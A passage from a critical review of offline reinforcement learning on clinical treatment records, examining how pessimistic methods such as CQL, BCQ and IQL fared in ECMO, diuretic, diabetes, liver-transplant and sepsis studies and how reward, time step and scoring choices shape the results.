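Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, or ECMO, takes over the work of the heart or lungs by adding oxygen to the blood outside the body. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues had records from only 78 children on ECMO, averaging 80 hours each. Every hour, their policy could raise, lower or leave unchanged each of four settings: the blood flow and oxygen flow through the machine, and the oxygen concentrations in the machine and the ventilator. The reward depended on hourly changes in measures such as blood pressure and lactate, and neurological injury or recovery changed it by larger amounts, up to 10 points.

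The study started from fitted Q-iteration, a form of Q-learning that refits the whole model in each round. It used decision trees instead of a neural network. The pessimistic version applied the SPIBB rule, with thresholds measured in hours spent in similar states. The study also included a clone.

| Policy | Value by FQE | Disagreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Without pessimism | −0.18 | 68% |
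| At least 5 similar hours | −3.04 | 20% |
| At least 10 similar hours | −3.56 | 11% |
| At least 15 similar hours | −3.56 | 9% |
| Clone | −4.32 | 6% |

Each increase in the threshold brings the policy closer to the clinicians' decisions, and its estimated value falls or stays the same. Judged by FQE alone, the best choice would be no pessimism. The researchers distrust that result, with good reason. FQE used the same type of tree model as the policy, with the same settings and training patients, so it probably makes some of the same errors. This also casts doubt on the pessimistic policy's lead of 1.28 over the clone, though less so, because that policy departs from the records less often than the policy without pessimism.

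To choose between the policies, Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues used a balance score, the harmonic mean of value and agreement. The policy with a threshold of 5 scored highest (0.65), ahead of the clone (0.50) and the version without pessimism (0.47). A harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low, so the score favours a policy in the middle by design.

The threshold also counts hours instead of children. In each round, the researchers divided the two-thirds of the records available for training into 100 groups of similar states, which leaves about 42 hours per group. A single child could supply all five hours needed to support a change. This would be much weaker evidence than hours from five different children, because consecutive hours in one child's stay are likely to be similar.

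### Diuretics for breathlessness

The loop-diuretic study by Lee and colleagues (not the team that studied dexmedetomidine) involved far more patients and a much simpler decision. It covered 36,570 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital by patients who had needed extra oxygen in the first 24 hours. Each day, for up to eight days, the policy decided only whether to give a loop diuretic. The reward was 100 points for survival and −100 for death.

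BCQ, combined with the penalty for uncertainty and the rule for deferring to clinicians, kept the policy close to recorded practice. In 58 of the 60 states, the final policy either deferred to the clinicians or recommended what most of them already did.

Lee and colleagues separately analyzed the 2019 stays that included one of these two states. Weighted importance sampling estimated mortality at 2.2% under the policy, compared with 3.8% under the clinicians, a difference of 1.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.7). None of these patients were in the policy's training data, and its overall effective sample size was in the thousands.

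The researchers also applied their scoring method to the clinicians' own estimated policy. It gave a mortality of 6.2%, the same as the recorded figure for 2019. Importance sampling passes this test more easily than FQE, because the clinicians' weights are all close to 1. Still, the FQE values in the glucocorticoid and dexmedetomidine studies fail the same test.

The estimate could still be wrong if doctors acted on something the data omit. Each of the 60 states combines patients who differ in many ways, and doctors may have given diuretics to those with more fluid in their lungs. The study also doesn't show how much pessimism contributed, because Lee and colleagues never removed BCQ's limit or the penalty for uncertainty. They did remove the deferral rule, the repeated data splits and the choice among state definitions, one at a time. They also didn't report results for a clone, although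 a policy that followed the majority in every state would differ from theirs in only two of the 24 states where theirs makes a recommendation.

### Three different claims

Researchers who report that pessimism worked can mean that it made the estimated values less inflated, that it brought the recommended doses closer to the clinicians', or that patients would be better off. The studies support these claims to very different degrees.

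| Study | Run without pessimism? | Clone? | Values less inflated? | Doses closer to clinicians'? | Patients better off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, Kaushik and colleagues | Yes | No | Not measured | Yes | No estimate |
| Sepsis, Wanjari | Only plain IQL | No | Not measured | Only in the last windows | No estimate |
| Steroids, Zhang and colleagues | No | No | Not shown | Not tested | Impossible FQE values |
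| Ventilation, Kondrup and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Reported | Yes | FQE only |
| Sedation, Romero-Hernández and Camara | No | No | Not measured | Not tested | Correlation only |
| Delirium, Lee and colleagues | No | No | Not shown | Not tested | Scores conflict |
| ECMO, Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Lower, but true values unknown | Yes | FQE only |
| Diuretics, Lee and colleagues | No | No | Not measured | Not tested | Estimated gain in two states |

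The best-supported claim is that pessimistic methods chose doses closer to the clinicians', but they are designed to do that. Agreement with clinicians is also a limited measure, since in the ECMO study the clone agreed with them more often than any pessimistic policy did. An estimated value can fall because its error has shrunk or because the policy has become worse. Without a known return, the two can't be told apart, so a lower value doesn't show that the estimates are less inflated.

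The diuretic study, which concerns two groups of patients and a yes-or-no decision, has the strongest evidence that patients would be better off. None of the eight studies reports a prospective test, in which clinicians receive the recommendations for new patients and researchers follow the outcomes. The dexmedetomidine team plans a study to compare the recommendations with clinicians' decisions and assess patients' outcomes. If the results are promising, the team plans to run a small feasibility trial.

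## What has been found on chronic-disease records?

Treatment decisions and their results come much more slowly in chronic care than in sepsis, where doctors make a new decision every few hours and usually learn within weeks whether the patient survives. In type 2 diabetes, doctors judge a prescription by HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months, so they can't see a new drug's full effect until a later visit. The heart and kidney damage that the drug should prevent may take years to appear.

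Researchers tend to reward an early sign of success, such as the HbA1c result at the next visit. A drug that lowers blood sugar but doesn't prevent complications can then receive nearly the same reward as one that does both. The gaps between visits also vary. If the discount factor applies once per visit, the reward at the next visit is discounted equally whether that visit is one month or six months away.

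Some patients stop coming to a clinic, so its records miss their later outcomes. Suppose 100 people start a new drug, 30 feel unwell on it, and 20 of those 30 move to another clinic. Of the 80 who return, 10 report feeling unwell, so the rate looks like 12.5% instead of 30%. EpiCare avoids this problem because it records how every simulated patient's care ends. Pessimism doesn't correct it, because a drug can have many records and still be missing its worst outcomes.

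It is unclear whether chronic care offers fewer decisions to learn from than intensive care does. In *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) claim that chronic disease suits reinforcement learning better than intensive care because each patient generates dozens to hundreds of decision points a year. But their list of actions includes scheduling and outreach calls as well as prescriptions, and changes of treatment are much rarer.

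### When most prescriptions stay the same

In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) trained CQL on a Singapore diabetes registry with 1,302,461 outpatient visits by 71,863 patients, about 18 each. The state had 55 variables, including the previous prescription. At each visit, the policy chose among 13 options: keep the current drugs, raise their doses, lower their doses, or add a drug from one of ten classes. The reward added 1 point if HbA1c was at most 7% at the next visit, and subtracted 2 for severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) and 4 for complications or death.

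Doctors left the prescription unchanged at 64.0% of visits and chose the rarest option at 0.01%. Even when HbA1c was above 7%, they left the prescription unchanged at 51.2% of visits. Nambiar and colleagues suspect clinical inertia, in which doctors with too little time or expertise fail to step up an inadequate treatment. Some of these decisions may have been right, since the appropriate HbA1c target depends on the patient's frailty, risk of hypoglycaemia and life expectancy.

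Because "no change" has the largest share in most states, CQL's penalty tends to preserve any such inertia.

### Resampling the records

Nambiar and colleagues tried to correct this by changing the training data and leaving the CQL loss as it was:

1. Count the training records for each treatment and calculate the average, σ. In the diabetes data, σ is about 60,000.
2. Choose a target size, *K* times σ.
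3. Draw that many records at random for each treatment that is above the target, below it, or both, depending on the version. The draws keep the mix of age, sex, ethnicity and years with diabetes roughly the same.
4. Train CQL on the new dataset. Keep the validation and test records unchanged.

The weight *w* is a treatment's share of the data after resampling divided by its share before.

| Version | What happens to the records | Smallest *w* | Largest *w* |
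|---|---|---|---|
| Undersampling | Treatments above *K*σ shrink to *K*σ | 0.27–0.39 | 2.7–5.5 |
| Oversampling | Treatments below *K*σ grow to *K*σ | 0.66–0.82 | 255–407 |
| Both | Every treatment gets σ records | 0.12 | 776 |

These are the diabetes weights, and the ranges cover the values of *K* tested. Because the draws for each treatment come from its own records, resampling does not change how patients in a given state responded to it. It does change how common the treatment looks, which is what CQL's penalty depends on. If *b* is a treatment's original share in a state, its new share is

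$$b'(a\mid s)=\frac{w_a\,b(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}w_{a'}\,b(a'\mid s)}$$

Nambiar and colleagues leave out the denominator, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than 100%.

### Why rebalancing weakens pessimism

In the earlier example, doctors gave a common treatment to 95 patients and a rare one to five. With α at 1, CQL would choose the rare treatment only if it had an advantage of 9.5 points. If resampling gives each treatment half the records, the required advantage falls to zero for any α. Resampling also gives the squared error for the rare treatment ten times as much weight, so the network fits those five patients' outcomes more closely, including any that were due to luck.

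The combined version can reverse the penalty. Suppose that, for patients in the same clinical state, doctors gave the rarest diabetes treatment to 1% and made no change for the rest. With weights of 776 for the rare treatment and 0.12 for no change, the rare treatment would make up over 98% of that state's records after resampling. CQL would then penalise "no change" as the unusual choice.

Copying records adds no information about the treatment. Judging from the largest weight, the rarest option had about 80 training visits, which the combined version turned into 60,000. For a yes-or-no outcome, a 95% Hoeffding margin is about 14 percentage points with 80 visits and about half a point with 60,000. Any method whose margin depends on the amount of data, including POLAR and the Bayesian method, would have too narrow a margin if it counted the copies as new patients.

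Undersampling is safer in this respect because it mainly discards records of common treatments, which have plenty. It is also a reasonable response to inertia if the common choice is worse. But resampling promotes rarely used drugs whether doctors neglect them or avoid them for good reason.

### Results for diabetes

Nambiar and colleagues split the patients at random three times and compared CQL with a double deep Q-network (DDQN), which has no pessimism. The table gives averages over the three splits, with standard deviations for the weighted importance sampling (WIS) scores.

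| Policy | Agreement with doctors | More treatment when HbA1c is above 7% | WIS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 40.3% | −6.7 ± 3.5 |
| DDQN | 1.5% | 97.5% | −3.1 ± 1.6 |
| CQL, α = 1 | 62.5% | 37.8% | 3.7 ± 1.0 |
| CQL, α = 0.1 | 50.7% | 57.5% | 5.5 ± 1.0 |
| CQL, oversampling, *K* = 0.8 | 61.5% | 40.8% | 4.1 ± 1.4 |
| CQL, undersampling, *K* = 0.4 | 36.6% | 73.5% | 5.1 ± 1.1 |
| CQL, both | 41.3% | 76.1% | 5.7 ± 0.4 |

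DDQN almost never matched the doctors' decisions, and it recommended stepping up treatment at nearly every visit where the patient was above the target. CQL agreed with the doctors far more often, at 62.5% of visits, but a policy that always recommended "no change" would have agreed at about 64%.

The study's safety rules are a more useful test because they come from clinical guidelines. One rule forbids starting SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, in patients with poor kidney function. DDQN broke it at 12% of the visits where it applied, while CQL with α = 1 broke it at 0.4%. Resampling removed some of the protection that pessimism provided under another rule, which forbids starting sulphonylureas, an older class, in patients over 70. CQL obeyed that rule 98.7% of the time without resampling but only 93.1% with the combined version, the same rate as DDQN.

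A simple filter can enforce such rules by removing forbidden drugs before the policy picks the highest Q-value. With this filter, the combined version's WIS score fell from 5.7 to 4.7, while CQL with α at 0.1 stayed at 5.5. It is therefore doubtful that resampling is better than a smaller α. Both make CQL less pessimistic, and the difference between their scores is within the variation between splits.

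Oversampling barely changed CQL's recommendations, although it gave some treatments hundreds of times their original weight. After oversampling, "no change" still made up 42–52% of the training records. Undersampling reduced that share to 17–25% and had a much larger effect. The number of "no change" records therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of copies of rare treatments.

### Why the doctors' score is so low

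The WIS scores are weak evidence that any of these policies would help patients. If agreement were independent from visit to visit, a policy that agreed with doctors 62.5% of the time would match every treatment decision for only about three of the 14,000 test patients over an average of 18 visits. Real agreement is less evenly spread across patients, so more would match, but Nambiar and colleagues report no effective sample size. DDQN would match hardly anyone, so its score must come almost entirely from patients whose doctors chose treatments it would not have chosen.

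The doctors' score is also suspect. The average recorded return of 14,000 patients should hardly vary between random splits, yet this score has a standard deviation of 3.5. Nambiar and colleagues seem to have given each recorded treatment a probability near 1 and then divided by the estimated probability that doctors would choose it. Patients with unusual prescriptions would then dominate the score, so it would not measure how the doctors' patients fared on average.

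Their results for 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III suggest the same problem. With rewards of 1 for survival and −1 for death, the doctors scored 0.095, as if nearly half the patients had died. Gottesman and colleagues found 21% mortality in their own MIMIC-III sepsis patients, which would give a score of 0.58 before discounting. The two groups of patients differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

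On the sepsis records, CQL scored 0.175 with α at 1, 0.203 with α at 0.1 and 0.210 with the combined resampling. The last two scores differ by less than half a percentage point of survival, and their standard deviations are five to ten times that difference. The sepsis comparison did not include DDQN, and neither disease had a behavior-cloning baseline. The study shows on real records that pessimism prevents the extreme recommendations of plain Q-learning, but it does not show that CQL improves on imitating clinicians.

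### Matching livers to patients

The liver-transplant study by Melehy and colleagues included policies trained to predict the doctors' decisions. It used data from the US national transplant registry for 2017 to 2022. Of 45,635 candidates, 17% died on the waiting list and 63% received a liver. Of those who received one, 7% lost the graft or died within a year. After exclusions, 43,595 candidates remained, with about five decisions each.

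Melehy and colleagues treated each new MELD score, a measure of liver disease severity, as a decision to wait, delist the patient or transplant a particular donor's liver. Their data did not show which organs doctors had declined, so they randomly picked one donor with the same blood type from those available around that time, about eight on average, and assumed doctors had declined that liver. Because this counts a liver that nobody offered as a refusal, it may make transplanting a good liver look rarer than it was and so increase CQL's penalty for it.

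The researchers tried six values of α from 0 to 1 and chose 0.1. Smaller values showed signs of overestimated Q-values, and larger ones fitted the data poorly. They compared the chosen model with supervised models and with simple rules that transplant whenever the MELD score passes a threshold. On the test data, where doctors had carried out 5,334 transplants, the main results were:

| Policy | Transplants chosen | Failed pairs avoided | Successful patients still transplanted | Waiting-list deaths given a transplant |
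|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 6,927 | 73% | 93% | 47% |
| Clone, boosted trees | 2,805 | 65% | 80% | 11% |
| Graft-failure predictor, boosted trees | 8,916 | 72% | 78% | 59% |
| MELD threshold of 15 | 33,247 | 7% | 95% | 91% |
| MELD threshold of 30 | 8,653 | 62% | 49% | 41% |

CQL did better than the clone on all three outcome measures, but it also chose about two and a half times as many transplants. A policy that chooses more transplants is more likely to include patients who later died waiting. A fairer comparison would have lowered the clone's threshold for transplanting until both policies chose the same number of transplants. The table also leaves out CQL with α set to 0, which would have shown how much the penalty contributed.

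The percentages do not measure how patients would have fared. A failed pair counts as avoided if the model declines that donor, but nobody knows whether the patient would have done better with another. A successful patient counts as preserved even if the model chooses an earlier donor, whose liver might have failed. The 73% and 93% therefore measure different things, and the main results do not include the share of successful original pairs that the model would have declined.

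Survival after actual transplants is better evidence. Patients survived longer when the model accepted the donor they had received than when it declined that donor, even within groups that two existing scores rated as high-risk. The model had therefore learned something about which donor-patient pairs do well, though a good supervised predictor might find the same pattern.

In a second test, each liver could go to only one patient. CQL assigned transplants to 85% of the candidates who had died waiting, but also to 67% of those who had recovered without one. It assigned 7,382 transplants in total, about 2,000 more than doctors had carried out. The researchers acknowledge that donors were far less scarce in the simulation than in reality. They also left out regional allocation rules and say that the model is not ready for clinical use.

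### Other long-term conditions

Singh and colleagues note that chronic disease has not been a main target of reinforcement learning in health care. Comparable tests of pessimism on records of hypertension, kidney disease, HIV or depression are hard to find. Access to data is one likely reason. MIMIC is public, but Melehy and colleagues needed a licence to use the transplant registry. Chronic-disease outcomes also take years of follow-up to observe, whereas an intensive-care database captures its outcomes within weeks.

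Several newer projects use much larger datasets but don't test pessimism. *Optimizing long term disease prevention with reinforcement learning* (2025) presents Duramax, a system for managing blood lipids. On records covering 29.7 million months of treatment, its policy had an estimated value of 93, compared with 68 for clinicians. Cardiovascular risk was 6% lower when clinicians' decisions matched the policy's. As with the U-shaped plots in sepsis, patients whose treatment matched may have been healthier to begin with.

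*Diabetes Lifestyle Medicine Treatment Assistance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, 2025) uses survey data from 119,555 people to recommend lifestyle changes for type 2 diabetes. The survey is cross-sectional, so it describes people at one point in time and cannot show what happened after someone changed their habits. Tang treats each recommendation as a single decision and compares the results with prescriptions from three physicians.

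Chronic care usually moves slowly, but in type 1 diabetes, glucose sensors and insulin pumps record data throughout the day. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* trains a separate BCQ policy for each patient from records of glucose, meals, exercise and insulin. This avoids mixing data from patients who respond differently, but each policy can learn only from doses that one person has taken.

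Singh and colleagues propose dealing with poor decisions in the records by giving more weight to decisions by more capable clinicians, rather than to rare treatments. In simulated type 2 diabetes, this brought 15 percentage points more patients under control than either the recorded policy or offline learning with equal weights, and equal weighting did worse than the recorded policy. This approach addresses inertia more directly than resampling does, since a rare treatment gains weight only if capable clinicians chose it. However, it requires a reliable measure of each clinician's ability, and so far it has been tested only on simulated patients.

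Which treatments count as rare also depends on where the records come from. EMJ's *Coronary Artery Disease AI Revealed Practice Gaps* describes an analysis of more than 41,000 adults with coronary disease that found treatment differed between hospitals and between men and women. If one hospital operates often and another seldom does, CQL would penalise surgery more heavily when trained on the second hospital's records, even if the patients and their outcomes were identical.

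## How far do the results depend on the dataset, the time step and the score?

Studies of pessimism differ in their patients, rewards, time steps and scoring methods, and any of these could explain why CQL comes out ahead in some studies but not in others. Only a few comparisons on treatment records have changed one of these choices while keeping the others fixed, and most of them used MIMIC patients.

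### Random treatment ahead of CQL

In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested how much results depend on the reward and the scoring method. They used the standard MIMIC-III sepsis task, with 46 measurements, 25 treatments and four-hour windows. They trained plain deep Q-learning (DQN), CQL, IQL, BCQ and a behaviour clone, and compared them with five naive policies, including random treatment, no drugs, and the largest dose of both drugs every time. They scored the ten policies on nine measures, in 13 groups of patients, with three rewards and five random seeds, which gave 17,550 results. All of these come from one set of test patients, so the evidence is much less varied than one might expect from so many results.

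The table gives the main scores for a reward based on NEWS2, a bedside warning score that rises as vital signs become abnormal. The values are negative because this reward consists only of penalties.

| Policy | WIS | WIS, bootstrapped | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −3.79 | −3.88 | −0.14 |
| Random treatment | −3.84 | −4.40 | −0.35 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −4.48 | −0.71 |
| Clone | −4.22 | −4.62 | −0.36 |
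| BCQ | −4.58 | −5.41 | −1.54 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −5.76 | −1.55 |
| Largest doses | −4.62 | −4.81 | −0.19 |
| IQL | −5.83 | −5.31 | −0.51 |

Patients treated by the doctors had an average return of −4.39. Random treatment scores higher than the doctors, the clone and all three pessimistic methods under weighted importance sampling (WIS). Giving everyone the largest doses ranks second under the doubly robust score, behind DQN. Luo and colleagues expect doctors to do better than a naive policy, so they take such results as a sign that the scoring method is unreliable.

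The doubly robust values are implausible for every policy. A score of −0.14 would require nearly normal vital signs throughout the stay and almost no deaths in patients whose recorded average score was −4.39.

DQN leads CQL on all three scores, but DQN's recommendations rarely matched the doctors' treatment. On F1, which measures agreement from 0 to 1, DQN scored 0.06, the clone 0.31 and CQL 0.33. On WIS, CQL leads the clone by 0.12, which is small compared with the variation of 1.43 between CQL's training runs.

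BCQ's scores are almost the same as those for withholding both drugs. Its policy probably gave neither drug in most windows, because a strict threshold favors the most common choice, which was "no drugs".

### What each reward counts

The NEWS2 reward subtracts the patient's warning score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, in each window, and subtracts a further 1 if the patient dies. Before discounting, a patient who dies after three windows with a score of 0.8 has a total of −3.4, while one who survives after 18 windows with a score of 0.3 has a total of −5.4, so the early death gets a higher total than the slow recovery. WIS also tends to give too much influence to short stays, whose returns are less negative under this reward. This may help explain why random treatment scored higher than the doctors' treatment.

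The ranking changed with the other two rewards. Luo and colleagues counted how often each policy came first on any of the nine measures:

- With +100 for survival and −100 for death, CQL came first most often, and the learned policies generally beat the naive ones.
- With a reward that combined survival, organ-failure scores and lactate, as in Raghu and colleagues, the clone came first more often than any reinforcement-learning method.
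- With the NEWS2 reward, DQN came first most often.

These counts give a tiny lead the same weight as a large one. Four of the nine measures also score agreement with the doctors, which favours the clone.

The reward scale also affects how pessimistic CQL is. With α at 0.1 and rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the advantage that a treatment with a 5% share needs is half a percent of the difference between the two rewards. Under the NEWS2 reward, the advantage needed is almost the entire penalty for death. Luo and colleagues searched the same range of settings for every reward, so CQL may have been much less pessimistic with the reward where it did best.

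CQL's strongest result came from one of the 12 patient subgroups, in which warning scores fell quickly but fluctuated. CQL's WIS score there was −1.90, compared with −3.01 for the clone and −3.41 for the doctors. Luo and colleagues see this as evidence that reinforcement learning can find better treatment for certain patients. But membership of the subgroup depends on how patients fared after treatment began, so a doctor could not identify these patients in advance. The best of 12 results also tends to be an overestimate, an effect known as the optimiser's curse.

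Luo and colleagues tried to make the scores more reliable by calibrating their model of the doctors' choices, which means adjusting its predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies. The model had made its largest errors where it predicted low probabilities, which produce the largest weights. Calibration pushed more probabilities toward 0 and 1, which made the largest weights even larger. Some naive policies still outscored the doctors with every reward.

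Later studies have adopted parts of the advice in *Position*, which recommends comparing every method with a clone and with naive policies. The ECMO study included a clone, and the diuretic study checked that its scoring method reproduced the clinicians' recorded mortality. Many recent studies use fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which Luo and colleagues did not test. FQE doesn't remove the problem, since in the dexmedetomidine study it ranked random doses above those the clinicians in Seoul gave.

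Studies that share patients and preprocessing don't always use the same reward. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) uses the sepsis patients and preprocessing of Raghu and colleagues (2017), but its reward is the fall in the SOFA score from one window to the next. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the first score minus the last. If a patient's score falls from 10 to 4, the total reward is 6, even if she dies later.

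That study also tested scoring methods with between about 20% and 80% of the rewards hidden, where which rewards were hidden depended on their values. The existing methods' errors grew as more rewards went missing, while a new method stayed close to the score from complete data. Such gaps arise in hospitals because doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about.

Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup argue in *Reward the Reward Designer* that designing the reward is the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning in clinical care. They want researchers to benchmark rewards and publish them as contributions in their own right.

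### Changing the time step

Sun and Tang trained BCQ on the same sepsis patients with time steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. They cite an earlier study in which shortening the time step from 4 hours to 1 hour significantly altered the learned policy, but they know of no previous comparison that changed only the time step.

The length of the time window can change which treatments BCQ is able to recommend. Suppose doctors change a patient's dose once every eight hours. With 4-hour windows, half the windows contain a change, so BCQ can recommend either keeping or changing the dose. With 1-hour windows, doctors keep the dose in 87.5% of windows and change it in 12.5%. With a threshold of 0.3, BCQ only considers an alternative that doctors chose in at least 26% of windows, so it would never recommend a change, although the doctors' behaviour is the same in both cases. CQL's penalty depends on the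 same percentages, so shorter windows would also make it more pessimistic about changing a dose.

Shorter windows also make policies harder to score. An 80-hour record contains 10 decisions with 8-hour windows and 80 with 1-hour windows, so the shorter windows give a policy many more chances to differ from the doctors. On the validation data, the highest effective sample sizes (ESS) were above 350 for 8-hour windows and about 80 for 1-hour windows.

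To compare the policies fairly, Sun and Tang scored each one on the data for all four window lengths. They defined fluid doses by the hour, so the highest level meant at least 500 mL per hour whatever the window. When a policy's window was longer than the data's, its choice applied to every shorter window inside it. When a policy's window was shorter, the data had no measurements between its decisions, so the policy chose once and repeated the dose. Sun and Tang then converted the total fluid into the closest dose level for the longer window. Repeating the dose removes the main advantage of a 1-hour policy, which is that it can react within the hour.

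They also modelled the doctors' choices during training, either with a model that used the treatments of similar patients and stayed fixed or with a neural network. The table gives the average of each policy's four test scores, where 100 means every patient survives. The doctors' score was 94.1.

| Policy's time step | Similar patients, WIS | Similar patients, FQE | Neural network, WIS | Neural network, FQE |
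|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94.6 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| 2 hours | 95.1 | 96.1 | 93.7 | 94.2 |
| 4 hours | 94.1 | 95.4 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| 8 hours | 93.4 | 95.1 | 96.0 | 95.2 |

With the fixed model, the 2-hour policies have the highest average score by both WIS and FQE. Sun and Tang conclude that steps of 1 and 2 hours gave the best and most stable results in this setup. With the neural network, the 8-hour policies score highest by WIS and the 4-hour policies score highest by FQE. The 8-hour result is especially unreliable because three of its four scores have an effective sample size below 20.

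Even the advantage of shorter steps with the fixed model is uncertain, because the averages differ by less than two points and the 95% interval for a single WIS score typically extends two to three points either way. On the 4-hour data, all four policies trained with the fixed model have an FQE score of 95.30, and the 1-hour and 2-hour policies have identical WIS scores and ESS. After conversion, they probably made nearly the same recommendations.

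The comparison between the two models favours the fixed one, the similar-patients model. Sun and Tang used it for all the scores because the neural network gave a low ESS. Policies trained with the similar-patients model could choose only treatments that were also likely under the scoring model. This may partly explain why only 2 of those 16 policies fell below the required ESS, compared with 9 of the 16 trained with the neural network.

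The discount factor also complicates the comparison, since Sun and Tang used 0.99 per window in training for every window length. Survival 72 hours later is worth 91% of its full value with 8-hour windows but only 49% with 1-hour windows. The 1-hour policies therefore learned to favour quick recoveries more strongly. To keep the same patients for every window length, Sun and Tang also left out stays shorter than eight hours, which could skew the results.

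### Patients who never existed

Any fixed window can misrepresent what a doctor saw. Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure is 55 for two hours, she starts noradrenaline, and her pressure is 75 for the next two. A 4-hour window records an average pressure of 65 and a dose of noradrenaline. A method trained on that window treats the drug as if it was started at a pressure of 65, when it was started at 55. Sun and Tang avoid this error by pairing each state with the treatment given in the following window. That adds a delay, so the recorded treatment may be a response to something that happened after the state.

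Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, report that putting records into fixed time windows can make a policy perform worse while its retrospective scores misleadingly improve. The current version (2026) is titled *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning: A simulated trial*. Because the trial was simulated, the effect in a hospital could be larger or smaller.

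### Decisions at their real times

Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, built a dataset without fixed time windows from 376,310 decisions about intravenous insulin for 12,209 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV. Each blood glucose measurement counts as a decision, because that is when a clinician would most likely ask a model for advice. They then looked at the insulin rate from 5 minutes before the measurement to 30 minutes after it, or until shortly before the next measurement if that came sooner. They recorded whether staff kept the rate, stopped the infusion or changed the rate, and by how much.

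The reward measures glucose control, not survival, because it depends on the next glucose reading. It peaks at 0.51 for a reading of about 112 mg/dL, is positive between roughly 77 and 165 mg/dL, and is negative outside that range.

Frost and Harris trained two versions each of CQL and IQL. One version discounted future rewards by 0.95 per decision, regardless of the time between decisions. The other discounted them by 0.999 per minute, so a reward four hours away counted less than one an hour away. All four policies scored higher under FQE than recorded practice and a clone of it. For each method, the two versions learned different policies with different scores, and IQL with per-minute discounting scored highest.

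This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of irregular timing, because the second version also gave less weight to the future overall. The two discount factors are equal only when decisions are 51 minutes apart. Decisions in the dataset are about 90 minutes apart on average, which gives the second version a factor of 0.91 instead of 0.95. A fixed factor of 0.91 per decision would have been a fairer comparison. If Frost and Harris also scored each version with its own discounting, as their description suggests, the two scores are not on the same scale.

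CQL outperforms the clone, but this is hard to attribute to what CQL learned about insulin. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a maximum reward of 0.51, no patient's discounted return can exceed 10.2. Frost and Harris set the penalty weight α at 1, so an action taken 5% of the time needs an advantage of roughly 9.5 to be chosen, which is close to that maximum. As in the glucocorticoid study, such a strong penalty should usually keep CQL to the most common action.

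FQE's estimates for recorded practice and for the clone came close to the returns that patients actually had, a test that the glucocorticoid and dexmedetomidine studies failed. This is reassuring about the scoring of common decisions, but it doesn't check the value of decisions that staff seldom made. Frost and Harris acknowledge that FQE can extrapolate badly for those rare decisions, and they have not yet tried other scoring methods.

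### One method on three databases

*Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2026) tests one method on sepsis patients from three databases. The system, OPL-MT-MNAR, builds the patient's state from measurements, clinical notes and the pattern of recording, such as how often staff took blood tests or wrote notes. It then learns a policy with IQL. The data cover the first 72 hours in intensive care in four-hour windows, and the reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death in hospital.

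| Database | Clinicians, FQE | Learned policy, FQE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.528 | 0.679 | 0.151 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.521 | 0.634 | 0.113 |
| eICU | 0.534 | 0.604 | 0.070 |

The policy scores higher than the clinicians on all three databases. Without discounting, the difference would be 7.6 percentage points of survival on MIMIC-III but only 3.5 on eICU, which covers many hospitals. The two MIMIC databases come from the same hospital, so agreement between them is weak evidence of how a policy would perform elsewhere.

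Liang and colleagues report the clearest gains for the sickest patients. These patients also have more tests and notes, which give the system more information. But a policy that relies on how often staff order tests could perform poorly in a hospital with different routines, even if its patients are the same.

Frost and Harris's results and these results both show that a learned policy can score higher than recorded practice under FQE. They provide little evidence on whether CQL or IQL is better in general, because the insulin policies are rewarded for the next glucose reading and the sepsis policies for survival.

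### Different patients from the same database

Researchers who use the same database can study very different patients. Sepsis mortality was 21% in Gottesman and colleagues' MIMIC-III data but 5.9% in Sun and Tang's. Saving three more patients in every hundred would prevent about a seventh of the deaths in the first group and about half in the second.

Huang, Yang and Rahmani (2025), in *MIMIC-Sepsis*, tried to make patient selection reproducible. They published code that selects 35,239 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, about twice as many as in the original AI Clinician data. The data cover each patient from 24 hours before the suspected infection to 72 hours after it, in 4-hour windows. They include fluids, vasopressors, antibiotics and mechanical ventilation, the last two of which are missing from the usual list of 25 treatments.

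In their data, 14.5% of the patients died in hospital and 25.1% had died by 90 days, so the definition of survival changes the outcome for more than one patient in ten. These patients, who left hospital alive but died within the 90 days, count as successes if the reward is for surviving the hospital stay and as failures if it is for surviving 90 days. The AI Clinician used 90-day mortality, and Luo and colleagues switched to deaths in hospital because they expected these to be more closely linked to treatment.

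Huang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the data to predict whether a patient would need vasopressors in the next 24 hours. Its AUROC was 0.78 without information about earlier treatment and 0.91 with it. That information would probably also improve a model of the doctors' choices. If so, leaving recent doses out of the state would change which treatments look rare, and so which ones CQL penalises or BCQ excludes.

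Filling gaps in the records can also give a policy information that doctors did not have. For measurements that are rarely missing, Huang and colleagues use linear interpolation, which draws a line between the readings before and after a gap. If lactate is 4 at noon and 2 at eight in the evening, the filled-in value at four o'clock is 3. That value reflects the later improvement, so a policy trained on it could appear to predict a recovery.

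Even a public dataset needs checking before researchers compare results. The published table for MIMIC-Sepsis gives vasopressor use as 16.9%, but the share of patients who received vasopressors, antibiotics and ventilation as 23.3%. The two figures can't both be shares of the same patients, because everyone in the second group received vasopressors.

### Which conclusions hold up?

| Conclusion | What differed between the comparisons | Does it hold? |
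|---|---|---|
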